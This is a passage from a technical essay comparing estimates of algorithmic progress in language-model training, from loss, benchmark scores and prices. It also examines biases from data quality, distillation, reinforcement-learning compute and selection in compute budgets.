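The LLaMA 3.1 estimate is so high because a low k affects the calculation twice. Compute accounts for less of the rise in capability, which leaves a larger Δb, and Δb is then divided by a smaller number. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why k is lower for this family. They trust this estimate less than the others but had no strong reason to exclude it. The 95% intervals are also too narrow, because they include uncertainty in the trend of b but not in each family's k, which comes from only four models.

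A rough check supports the central estimate. If the frontier gains 0.55 units a year and algorithms add 0.297 of them, compute adds about 0.25. Dividing by 0.168 implies that log compute grows by 1.5 a year, so compute grows 4.5x a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports the same growth in compute for notable training runs since 2010. The match is only approximate, because the 0.55 trend and the estimate of Δb come from somewhat different sets of models.

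Other ways of estimating k from the same data give very different rates. The slope across all models with known compute is 0.22, which implies a gain of 2.7x a year. That gain is probably too low, because models with more compute also use better methods, which makes the slope steeper. A regression on compute and release date gives 20x a year, with an interval of 7x to 40x. Like the earlier regressions on loss, it can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of methods.

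The estimate also depends on which models define the trend in b. The most capable model at a given date may lead because of a very large budget rather than efficient methods. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from 6x to 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

All these calculations assume that k stays the same as methods improve, which Ho, Denain and colleagues call the most crucial shortcoming of their approach. If better algorithms raise k, the saving in compute could be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. The researchers had too few frontier models trained at very different amounts of compute to test this, so their results assume that the gain is independent of scale. The three LLaMA families have different values of k, but each value depends on so few models that the differences are weak evidence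 either way.

### Drawing lines through the most efficient models

Comparing the compute of models with equal capability avoids the need to estimate k. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this as a check, grouping models into bands 0.3 capability units wide and tracking the least compute used to reach each band. The yearly gains ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. They trusted their main method more because few models defined each trend in this check.

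*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this direct comparison as its main method. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Scher distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Catch-up can be faster because later developers can train on existing models' outputs and know that the capability is achievable.

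Scher used training-compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a score on the index, such as 30 points, and find the first model that reached it.
2. Find each later model that reached the same score with less training compute than any model before it.
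3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

Repeating this at intervals of five points produced 12 lines, each based on two to eight models. The yearly gains range from about 2x to about 30,000x, with a median of 16x. Scher also averaged the slopes using subjective weights, giving somewhat less weight to the two lowest scores and none to the three highest, where very few models were available. This average is 1.76 factors of ten a year, or 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x in the title.

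Leaving out the 30,000x line, for a score of 45, lowers the weighted average slope from 1.76 to about 1.39 factors of ten, and the yearly gain from 57x to 25x. The line begins in February 2025 with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold that week. In a similar example from Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain each month would compound to 5^12, or over 200 million, in a year.

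One critic argued that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. The critic's explanation was that their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. If so, the estimate describes how quickly other models catch up with Grok and Llama, which could be quite different from how quickly they catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

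Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x a year, and the median stayed at 16x. The lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40, which include neither model, also show gains of 16x to 26x. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but pointed out that removing two models had still changed the average noticeably. More broadly, the critic objected to the spread of the results. When Scher used only the compute estimates in which Epoch AI has most confidence, individual lines ranged from 1.2x to 19,000x a year, which suggests that no average is reliable. Scher and the critic were closer on the likely rate. The critic agreed that 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress and predicted that the compute needed to reach one high score on the index would fall about 13x over the next year, while Scher predicted 20x.

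Errors and gaps in the data could raise the estimate. The method selects the model with the lowest recorded compute, so understating one model's compute can determine the slope, while most overstatements have no effect. Scher found that incorrect compute estimates for a few models had pushed the result of an early version of the analysis to about 200x. The lines for the lowest scores also start too high, because weaker models from before 2023 lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is therefore the first model in the dataset above 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, and the line for 5 points starts with much more compute than that score required.

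A comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen series avoids some of these problems, because Scher calculated the compute of both. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is a reduction in compute of about 40x a year, although a single pair can't establish a general rate. MIRI's overall estimate of catch-up progress, which also takes the other literature into account, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

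### Inferring efficiency from prices

Prices can also be used to estimate a residual for the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run entire benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model read and produced by the lowest available price per token. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, can be cheap per token but expensive per question.

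For each benchmark they then fitted the equation

ln(price) = c₀ + c₁ × logit(score) + c₂ × t

where t is time in years and the logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c₂ measures how fast the price changes at a constant score, and e^(−c₂) is the factor by which it falls each year. The main analysis includes only models on the price frontier, meaning that no earlier model offered a better score at a lower price. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 5.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 11.5x. On a set of mock competition problems in mathematics (AIME), it fell 11.7x, with an interval of 5.3x to 25.9x.

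These declines reflect cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins as well as better algorithms. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. For these models, the declines were 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on AIME. They assumed that the price of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30% a year, a factor of about 1.43. Dividing by this factor leaves 3.2x and 3.3x a year, which they interpret as algorithmic progress.

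In logarithms, the GPQA Diamond calculation is 1.53 − 0.36 = 1.17, and e^1.17 is 3.2. The residual is already in units of cost, so it doesn't need to be divided by a small exponent, and an error in the hardware trend changes the result only in proportion. The hardware trend may contain a small error. Gundlach and colleagues cite a source titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, but a 30% improvement in performance per dollar lowers the cost of a given performance by 23%, not 30%. Using 23% would raise both estimates to about 3.5x or 3.6x.

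The selection of models has a much larger effect. Including all open-weight models, rather than only those on the price frontier, lowers the adjusted figure to 1.9x a year for AIME and 0.85x for GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond figure would mean that efficiency declined, though its interval of 0.4x to 1.7x also includes modest progress. Gundlach and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that users who care about cost would choose frontier models, while other developers may be aiming for speed or for skills that the benchmark doesn't test. Their argument makes sense for estimating the best available price, but the restriction also removes later models that were more expensive and no better, which tends to steepen the measured decline in price.

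The rate also varies with the level of performance. Before adjustment for hardware, prices fell 31x a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7x a year for those in the lowest. A single rate of about 3x therefore averages quite different trends.

Models can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train. A developer can train a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes the model cheaper to use but raises the training compute needed for a given performance. This would appear as progress in the price-based estimate but as a step backwards in an estimate based on training compute.

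### Comparing the estimates

Anson Ho reviewed many of these results in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He estimates progress of about 10x a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is a personal judgement rather than the output of a fitted model, and Ho says it might change from day to day. In one check, he calculates a lower figure of 2x to 5x a year from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute.

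| Estimate | Output measured | Input accounted for | Models compared | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | Loss on three text collections | Parameters and training data | Published language models, 2012–2023 | About 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability frontier | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Training compute, converted with k | Most capable models at each date, from 2023 | 6x (1x to 50x) |
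| Ho, Denain and colleagues, efficiency frontier | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Training compute, converted with k | Models with the highest b at each date, from 2023 | 9x (3x to 40x) |
| MIRI | Average score on ten benchmarks | Training compute, compared at equal scores | Models that reached a score with the least compute, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME | Benchmark price, after the fall in hardware prices | Open-weight models on the price frontier, 2024–2025 | 3.2x and 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x) |
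| Epoch AI | General capability | All training compute | No single dataset | 10x (2x to 50x) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers pre-training, while the benchmark studies also include some of the gains from post-training, so they should show faster progress even if nothing else differed. MIRI's rate applies to developers who match a capability after someone else has reached it. It doesn't measure how much the best models would have improved on a constant budget, for which the capability-frontier estimate is more relevant. The price-based estimate measures changes in the cost of using models.

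Similar rates can therefore be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates: a halving time of 8 months based on loss, 7.5 months based on prices, and 6 months based on a guess of 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But the loss-based estimate is for the compute needed to train a model, while the price-based estimate is for the price of running one. These need not fall at the same speed, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for either. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower figure of about 1.6x a year, but it holds data and model size constant, so it leaves out savings from better data or a better choice of size.

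Other disagreements are between estimates of the same quantity. The Rosetta Stone paper's estimates range from 2.7x to 20x mostly because k is uncertain, and MIRI's estimates of 16x and 57x differ mostly because they use different averages. Better data could narrow both ranges.

The right estimate depends on the purpose. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could restrain AI by banning training runs above a set amount of compute. It cites a range of 3x to 60x a year for how fast compute requirements fall. Catch-up progress is the relevant quantity for this policy, because a limit stops working once developers can reproduce a dangerous capability with less compute than it allows. However, the low end of the range comes from the loss-based study, which excludes post-training.

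*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) needs a different rate to model whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency in the model is the amount of research these systems produce per unit of compute used to run them. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the answer, and that existing estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude. Price-based estimates measure something closer to this rate than estimates of training efficiency do, but using them would not remove the uncertainty, because the GPQA Diamond figure ranges from 0.85x to 3.2x a year depending on which open-weight models are included in the regression.

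## Unmeasured inputs and non-random compute choices

Estimates from loss, benchmark scores and prices all start with an improvement in performance and subtract the part that the recorded inputs explain. This subtraction can give the wrong answer even if performance depends only on the product A × C. If developers increased an input that the analyst did not record, the residual includes its effect. Developers also choose their compute budgets with some knowledge of how good their algorithms are. A regression that ignores this can give the wrong scaling exponent, and therefore the wrong split between compute and algorithms.

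### Mismeasured inputs in economics

Moses Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, found that growth in labour and capital explained only a small part of the rise in American output per person. He called the residual a "measure of our ignorance", because it could include anything he had not counted. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, tried to shrink the residual by measuring the inputs better. With conventional measures, growth in labour and capital explained 52% of American output growth between 1945 and 1965. The share rose to 97% after they gave more weight to better-educated workers, valued each type of capital by the services it provides, and adjusted for how intensively firms used their machines. Edward Denison criticised the adjustment for machine use as too large. They then reduced it, and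 the residual grew again.

Missing inputs affect estimates for AI in the same way. If an unrecorded input's contribution to performance grows each year by as much as an increase of q in log compute would add, the analyst estimates r + q instead of r, the true growth rate of log efficiency. An input whose contribution stays constant raises performance but doesn't change the estimated rate of progress, and one whose contribution shrinks makes the estimate too low.

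The adjustment for how intensively firms use machines closely resembles one for chip utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An analyst who estimates training compute by counting chips needs this adjustment, but one who calculates it from model size and data does not, because that calculation already counts the operations performed. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that confusion over utilisation inflates Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year. In Byrnes's example, a company buys more chips, utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record this recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain. But utilisation has only returned to its level before the purchase, so multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5x counts the recovery twice.

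A reader of the post listed the utilisation of five large training efforts between 2019 and 2025. The figures ranged from 30% to 55% with no steady rise, which suggests little lasting gain from higher utilisation. Gundlach similarly found that reductions in FLOP closely tracked reductions in training time in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Other software improvements were minor in comparison.

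### Data quality

Scaling laws treat a token of spam the same as a token from a textbook, so better text raises measured efficiency. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters should treat data as a third term beside compute and algorithms, because much of the progress left after accounting for compute comes from data. This is a judgement from experience, offered without detailed evidence. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. This spending gives the argument some support because it shows that developers value data highly, but it doesn't measure how much compute better data saves.

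Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the saving by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published training recipe (an architecture with its optimiser and settings) and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, useful pages selected by a trained classifier from a much larger scrape. Patel and Han trained models on different pairings of recipe and collection, with budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Loss on different text collections isn't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

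At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x, or 1.51x a year, and changing the recipe gave a gain of 3.7x, or 1.24x a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains on a logarithmic scale.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. If they multiplied, changing both would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 44, but the measured joint gain of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x over six years. The experiment shows that data contributed more than recipes in these models, but not the exact split.

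The benchmark also favours some kinds of data. Models trained on The Pile, which includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, scored lower on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText, but they might well score higher on a coding test. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large ones.

Byrnes had earlier guessed at a similar split by comparing training costs. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat, a recent open project, matches its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost might come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering optimisations and 8x from better data. He chose these factors to be consistent with the total, so they only illustrate his view and can't be used to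 test it.

The effect on loss-based estimates is less clear. Byrnes argues that better training data barely improves perplexity on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia articles. That may be true of general filtering, but the mix of sources can matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues cite a test of a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without increasing the total amount of data, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That 32% fall is equivalent to more than three years of progress at their estimated rate of around 10% a year. They expect the effect to be confined to a few models, such as GPT-2, from before developers commonly included Wikipedia in large training sets. The missing data makes those models' methods look worse than they were, so later progress looks faster.

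Growth in data quality inflates the estimate if algorithmic progress means only better learning methods, but much of the gain counts as algorithmic progress if the term also covers better data selection. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that FineWeb-Edu, the text used for nanochat, was itself selected by an automated filter. Text written by paid experts is closer to a purchased input under either definition.

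The distinction matters for forecasts because the two sources of progress face different limits. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were drawn from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by selecting from it. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic (AI-generated) text can expand that stock without harming performance.

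### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's recorded training compute usually leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation raises the measured efficiency of training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. By these figures, DistilBERT looks about 33 times as efficient as BERT. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and the two together used 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation saves compute for society overall only when many students share one teacher or when someone would have trained the teacher anyway.

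The size of the bias depends on which models the analyst follows. Distillation from a teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP lets a developer reproduce the teacher's capability with less compute, but it does not by itself let a developer exceed that capability with 10^25 FLOP. It therefore inflates estimates of catch-up progress more than estimates of progress among the most capable models. The student's compute may still be the right measure for a government that wants to know how soon others can reproduce a dangerous capability, provided that those others have access to a teacher.

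Excluding distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did, removes the bias only when developers disclose the distillation. Distillation can also involve a chain of models. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) reports that DeepSeek partly distilled its V3 model from a version of its reasoning model R1, which was based on an earlier model, V2.5. V3's training compute alone does not include the compute used in these earlier stages.

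A reader of Byrnes's post objected that distillation should produce a single jump rather than a continuing trend, because once every small model is a student, small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that the student needed for a given score keeps shrinking as teachers improve. For example, one developer might distil an older model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and another might distil a newer, better model into a student with 40 billion that does equally well. This reply is convincing for estimates that hold performance constant, and it means that growth in the teachers' compute can raise the measured rate of algorithmic progress year after year. Byrnes hypothesises that distillation is the main reason the price of running models at a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year, but he has no estimate of how much of the fall it explains.

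### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. They have a model attempt many tasks and reinforce the behaviour that leads to success. An analyst's figures can omit the compute for this extra training and the inference compute that the finished model uses to answer each question.

Ho and Berg estimated the total gain for early reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it used. Estimates for other benchmarks, and for Anthropic's Claude models, ranged from 1x to 100x, centred around 10x.

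Extra training compute can explain very little of this. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with, so accounting for it would still leave at least about 8x of a tenfold gain. Inference compute matters much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces about two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without this mode and attribute about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. A tenfold gain is then about 3.2x from each, multiplied together.

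The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The fitted curve also attributes all improvement between successive GPT models to compute, although their algorithms also improved. The curve is therefore too steep, and the method may understate the gain from reasoning.

Training compute for reinforcement learning may have become more important since then. *RL environments and RL for science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its models improved only through post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. But Ho and Berg think o3 may have had a newer base model, GPT-4.1. If the claim is broadly right, a dataset that records only pre-training would show no growth in compute over this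 period, and the whole improvement would count as algorithmic progress.

Suppose a developer keeps pre-training compute constant for a year but increases reinforcement-learning compute from 20% to 100% of that amount. Total training compute rises from 1.2 to 2.0 units, or 1.67x, so an analyst who records only pre-training overstates the year's efficiency gain by that factor. Epoch AI notes that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate its growth reliably. Even complete figures would leave a problem that Jorgenson and Griliches faced when measuring labour. A FLOP of reinforcement learning may improve mathematics scores more than a FLOP of pre-training does, but adding up FLOPs gives both the same weight, just as adding up hours worked gives a surgeon's hour the same weight as a cleaner's.

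Inference compute usually makes the residual from benchmark scores too high, because longer answers raise scores without raising training compute. In response to this objection to MIRI's estimate, Aaron Scher agrees that comparisons may be improper when models use very different amounts of inference compute, but he considers reasoning training as much a form of algorithmic progress as the transformer was. The price-based estimates avoid most of this bias because they count every token.

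The bias can also run the other way, with the residual understating progress in methods, if more developers save inference compute by training small models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models use up to 100 times the recommended amount of data.

### Compute budgets that depend on algorithms

A regression can give the wrong rate even when the dataset includes every input. In Ho and colleagues' equation, algorithmic efficiency depends only on the calendar date, which assumes that two models from the same month have equally good algorithms, whoever made them. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption does not allow for, for example, Anthropic having better methods than xAI in a given year.

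Compute efficiency can differ greatly between developers. A reader of Byrnes's post compared three model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 reached a given score with roughly a tenth of the compute that the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models from 2023 needed. Byrnes suspects that data explains much of the gap, since DeepMind used about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, an equation that estimates efficiency from the date alone would predict that the later models are more efficient.

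Such differences would only add noise if they were unrelated to compute, but a company decides how much to spend on a model after testing its algorithms in smaller experiments. Economists have known about this problem since Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described it in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (1944). A firm's managers know things about its productivity that a statistician can't observe, and they hire workers and buy machines accordingly. When the statistician regresses output on inputs, the estimated elasticities therefore include some of the effect of productivity. Solow avoided this regression by using income shares, which have no counterpart in AI.

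Whitfill works out the consequences for training data alone by assuming that model size is not a constraint and the irreducible loss is zero. In the notation used earlier for Ho and colleagues' equation, the true relationship is

ln L = ln b − d × ln D − v × t − d × ε

As before, d is the data exponent and v the yearly coefficient. The last term is new and contains ε, the amount by which a developer's data efficiency exceeds the average for its date, in log units. It averages zero and has no trend. Ho and colleagues' regression omits this term:

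ln L = ln b̂ − d̂ × ln D − v̂ × t

The hats mark estimates. If developers with more data tend to have better methods, their models have lower loss for both reasons, but the regression assigns both effects to data, so d̂ is too high. It is too low if those developers tend to have worse methods.

Either pattern is plausible. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers. Alternatively, a company with better algorithms may be able to release the best model without a huge dataset, while its rival needs more data to keep up. The critic of MIRI's estimate suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B fit this second pattern.

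Two more quantities are enough to describe the bias. Let g_D be the average yearly growth of ln D in the dataset, and let s be the slope of ε on ln D among models of the same date. An s of 0.2 would mean that a developer with 1% more data than its contemporaries is typically 0.2% more efficient in its use. Whitfill's formulas for a large sample then simplify to

d̂ = d × (1 + s)

v̂ = v − d × g_D × s

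When selection is positive (s > 0), the estimated exponent is too high and the estimated yearly coefficient too low, and both errors reduce the estimated rate of progress, v̂/d̂. By Whitfill's theorem, the estimated rate is too low whenever s is positive and too high whenever s is negative, as long as datasets grow over time, more data helps, algorithms improve and s is greater than −1.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the bias could be, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. He set the true data exponent to 0.37 and the true growth in data efficiency to 0.45 log units a year, which he describes as 45%. He then drew random values of ε that had a chosen correlation with ln D, generated artificial losses, and fitted the regression that omits ε. He repeated this 1,000 times for each correlation.

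| Correlation between ε and ln D | Estimated rate (true rate 45%) | As a yearly factor (true factor 1.57x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.18x |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.53x |

Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ. He set the standard deviation of ε to half the average cumulative progress in the dataset, and a smaller standard deviation would produce a smaller bias.

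### The claim of a ninefold overstatement

The simulation doesn't show the direction of selection among real developers. Whitfill looks for evidence in experiments where one team trained all the models with the same algorithms, so that selection could not affect the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues found a data exponent of about 0.37 in their reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 from published models. An exponent that is too low suggests negative selection. Since the rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by the exponent, Whitfill preliminarily concludes that Ho and colleagues overstate progress by a factor of about nine. Anson Ho, the lead author of the criticised study, has called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

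Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. The factor of nine also depends on which estimates one compares. Using the data exponent of 0.285 from the original Chinchilla fit would make the factor seven, and using Ho and colleagues' revised exponent of 0.030 would raise it to 12.

Dividing by nine is also not the full correction, because it changes the exponent and leaves the yearly coefficient as it was. By Whitfill's own formulas, selection shifts both. The calculation that follows is not in his note, but his formulas are enough to carry it out. Write r_D for the true growth rate of data efficiency, v/d, and r̂_D for the estimate, v̂/d̂. Combining the two formulas to remove s gives

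d × (r_D + g_D) = d̂ × (r̂_D + g_D)

Both sides equal the total yearly fall in log loss. The regression gets this total right whatever the selection, and misjudges only how much of it comes from growth in data. Solving for the true rate gives

r_D = (d̂/d) × (r̂_D + g_D) − g_D

This applies the identity r = τ/β − g to data instead of compute. It requires a value for g_D, which Whitfill does not report. But his simulation used the real dataset sizes, and the two estimates of 16.5% and 93% are consistent with a g_D of about 0.95, or growth of 2.6x a year. The table combines this value with Ho and colleagues' estimates, d̂ = 0.040 and v̂ = 0.036.

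| True data exponent d | Rate after changing only the exponent | Rate after the full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (no selection) | 0.90 (2.5x a year) | 0.90 (2.5x a year) |
| 0.05 | 0.72 (2.1x) | 0.53 (1.7x) |
| 0.06 | 0.60 (1.8x) | 0.28 (1.3x) |
| 0.08 | 0.45 (1.6x) | −0.03 (1.0x) |
| 0.37 | 0.10 (1.1x) | −0.75 (0.5x) |

With a true exponent of 0.37, the full correction implies that developers' data efficiency halved every year, which is hard to believe for a period that includes the transformer. The corrected rate is negative whenever datasets grew by more than about 11% a year, so its sign doesn't depend on the exact value of g_D. The selection would also have to be extreme, with an s of −0.89. A developer with ten times as much data as its contemporaries would be nearly eight times less efficient at using it, so it would gain almost nothing from the extra data. Selection therefore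 can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

Correcting for smaller amounts of selection, however, lowers the estimate more than simple division does. If the true exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.04, division would lower the estimated growth of data efficiency from 2.5x to 1.8x a year, but the full correction would lower it to 1.3x.

Part of the gap would exist even without selection. The exponent of 0.37 describes how fast one part of the reducible loss falls, whereas Ho and colleagues' main equation has no irreducible loss and has to fit the total, which would give it a low exponent. For a model with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives a loss of about 3.68, of which the data term contributes 1.06. One percent more data lowers that term by 0.37% but the total by only 0.11%. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters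 and 300 billion tokens, the total falls by about 0.02%.

A low exponent is also less harmful when it comes from fitting total loss than when it comes from negative selection. Fitting total loss lowers the yearly coefficient in about the same proportion as the exponent, at least over a narrow range of loss, so their ratio changes little. Negative selection lowers the exponent but raises the yearly coefficient.

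Ho and colleagues gave little weight to the idea that the missing irreducible loss could explain their low exponents. When they added the term, the exponents stayed similar, at 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data. But the fitted irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was zero, so the new equation was almost the same as the old one. The test therefore doesn't show whether a realistic value would change the exponents.

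The comparison of exponents is therefore poor evidence for a ninefold overstatement. A smaller bias in either direction remains possible, and it could still change the estimate substantially. Whitfill's own estimate of progress, made with Snodin and Becker and reported by Epoch AI, is 3x a year, close to Ho and colleagues' central figure, with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x.

### Ways to avoid the selection bias

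The most direct remedy is an experiment in which the researcher decides which algorithm to use with which compute budget, so that compute can't depend on the quality of the algorithm. Patel and Han did this by training the old and new recipes at the same set of budgets. However, experimenters can afford to train only small models, can test only published methods, and have to tune each method fairly. Patel and Han used the published learning rates for OLMo-2 but estimated suitable rates for the older recipes, and they think the true uncertainty in the gains from recipes is larger than their error bars.

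Whitfill also suggests using an instrument, something that changes how much compute a developer uses but is otherwise unrelated to the quality of its algorithms. The analyst would estimate the exponent only from the variation in compute that the instrument causes. A delayed shipment of chips is a possible instrument, but it would be invalid if it also affected algorithms, which it could because a developer short of chips has a reason to work harder on efficient methods. Whitfill does not name an instrument that meets the condition.

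A less demanding option is to measure the exponent in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, then combine it with the observed trends in loss and compute. This removes the need to separate the two effects by regression. Such exponents can be fairly precise. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 on their data exponent, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the fit barely changes under three different ways of counting a model's parameters. The analyst must use a loss trend from comparable text and subtract the same irreducible loss, or the mismatch between 0.04 and 0.37 will reappear in another form. Even with a well-measured exponent, the residual still includes the effects of any missing inputs.

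The Rosetta Stone paper applies the same idea to benchmark scores, using the LLaMA families. Both approaches work only if new methods leave the measured exponent or slope unchanged, as the multiplicative form assumes.

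## What the multiplicative form assumes

The multiplicative form states that

performance = G(A(t) × C)

Here C is training compute, A(t) is algorithmic efficiency at date t, and G is a function that converts effective compute into performance. G can have any shape as long as more effective compute always improves performance, such as the Chinchilla power law or the straight line that relates capability to log compute in the Rosetta Stone paper. The form assumes that G stays the same over time and that A does not depend on C.

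The logarithm of effective compute is ln A(t) + ln C, so better methods shift the curve of performance against log compute to the left by the same distance at every scale.

The multiplicative form assumes that a new method saves small and large developers the same proportion of compute. If the method triples A, a university group with 10^18 FLOP and a company with 10^25 FLOP can each match their previous performance with a third of the compute, though the company saves far more FLOP.

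Successive gains also multiply. If a threefold saving one year is followed by a twofold saving the next, the compute requirement falls by a factor of six over the two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that analysts conventionally multiply the gains from separate innovations too. This further assumes that an innovation saves the same factor whichever other innovations are already in use. The overlap between Patel and Han's gains from data and recipes shows that this assumption can fail.

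Finally, the form assumes that progress in methods is independent of growth in compute. Effective compute grows at the rate r + g. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, g would fall to zero and r would stay the same, provided that researchers kept finding improvements at the same pace.

### Other ways that methods can improve

Better methods could change the relationship between compute and loss in several other ways. The table describes how each change would look on a plot of log reducible loss against log compute, where a power law is a straight line.

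| What better methods change | Compute-equivalent gain | Old and new methods on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (the multiplicative form) | The same at every scale | Parallel lines |
| Effective parameters and effective data, by different factors | The same at every scale if developers always choose the best split | Parallel lines at the best split, otherwise a gap that varies |
| The scaling exponent | Grows or shrinks as a power of compute | Lines with different slopes that cross once |
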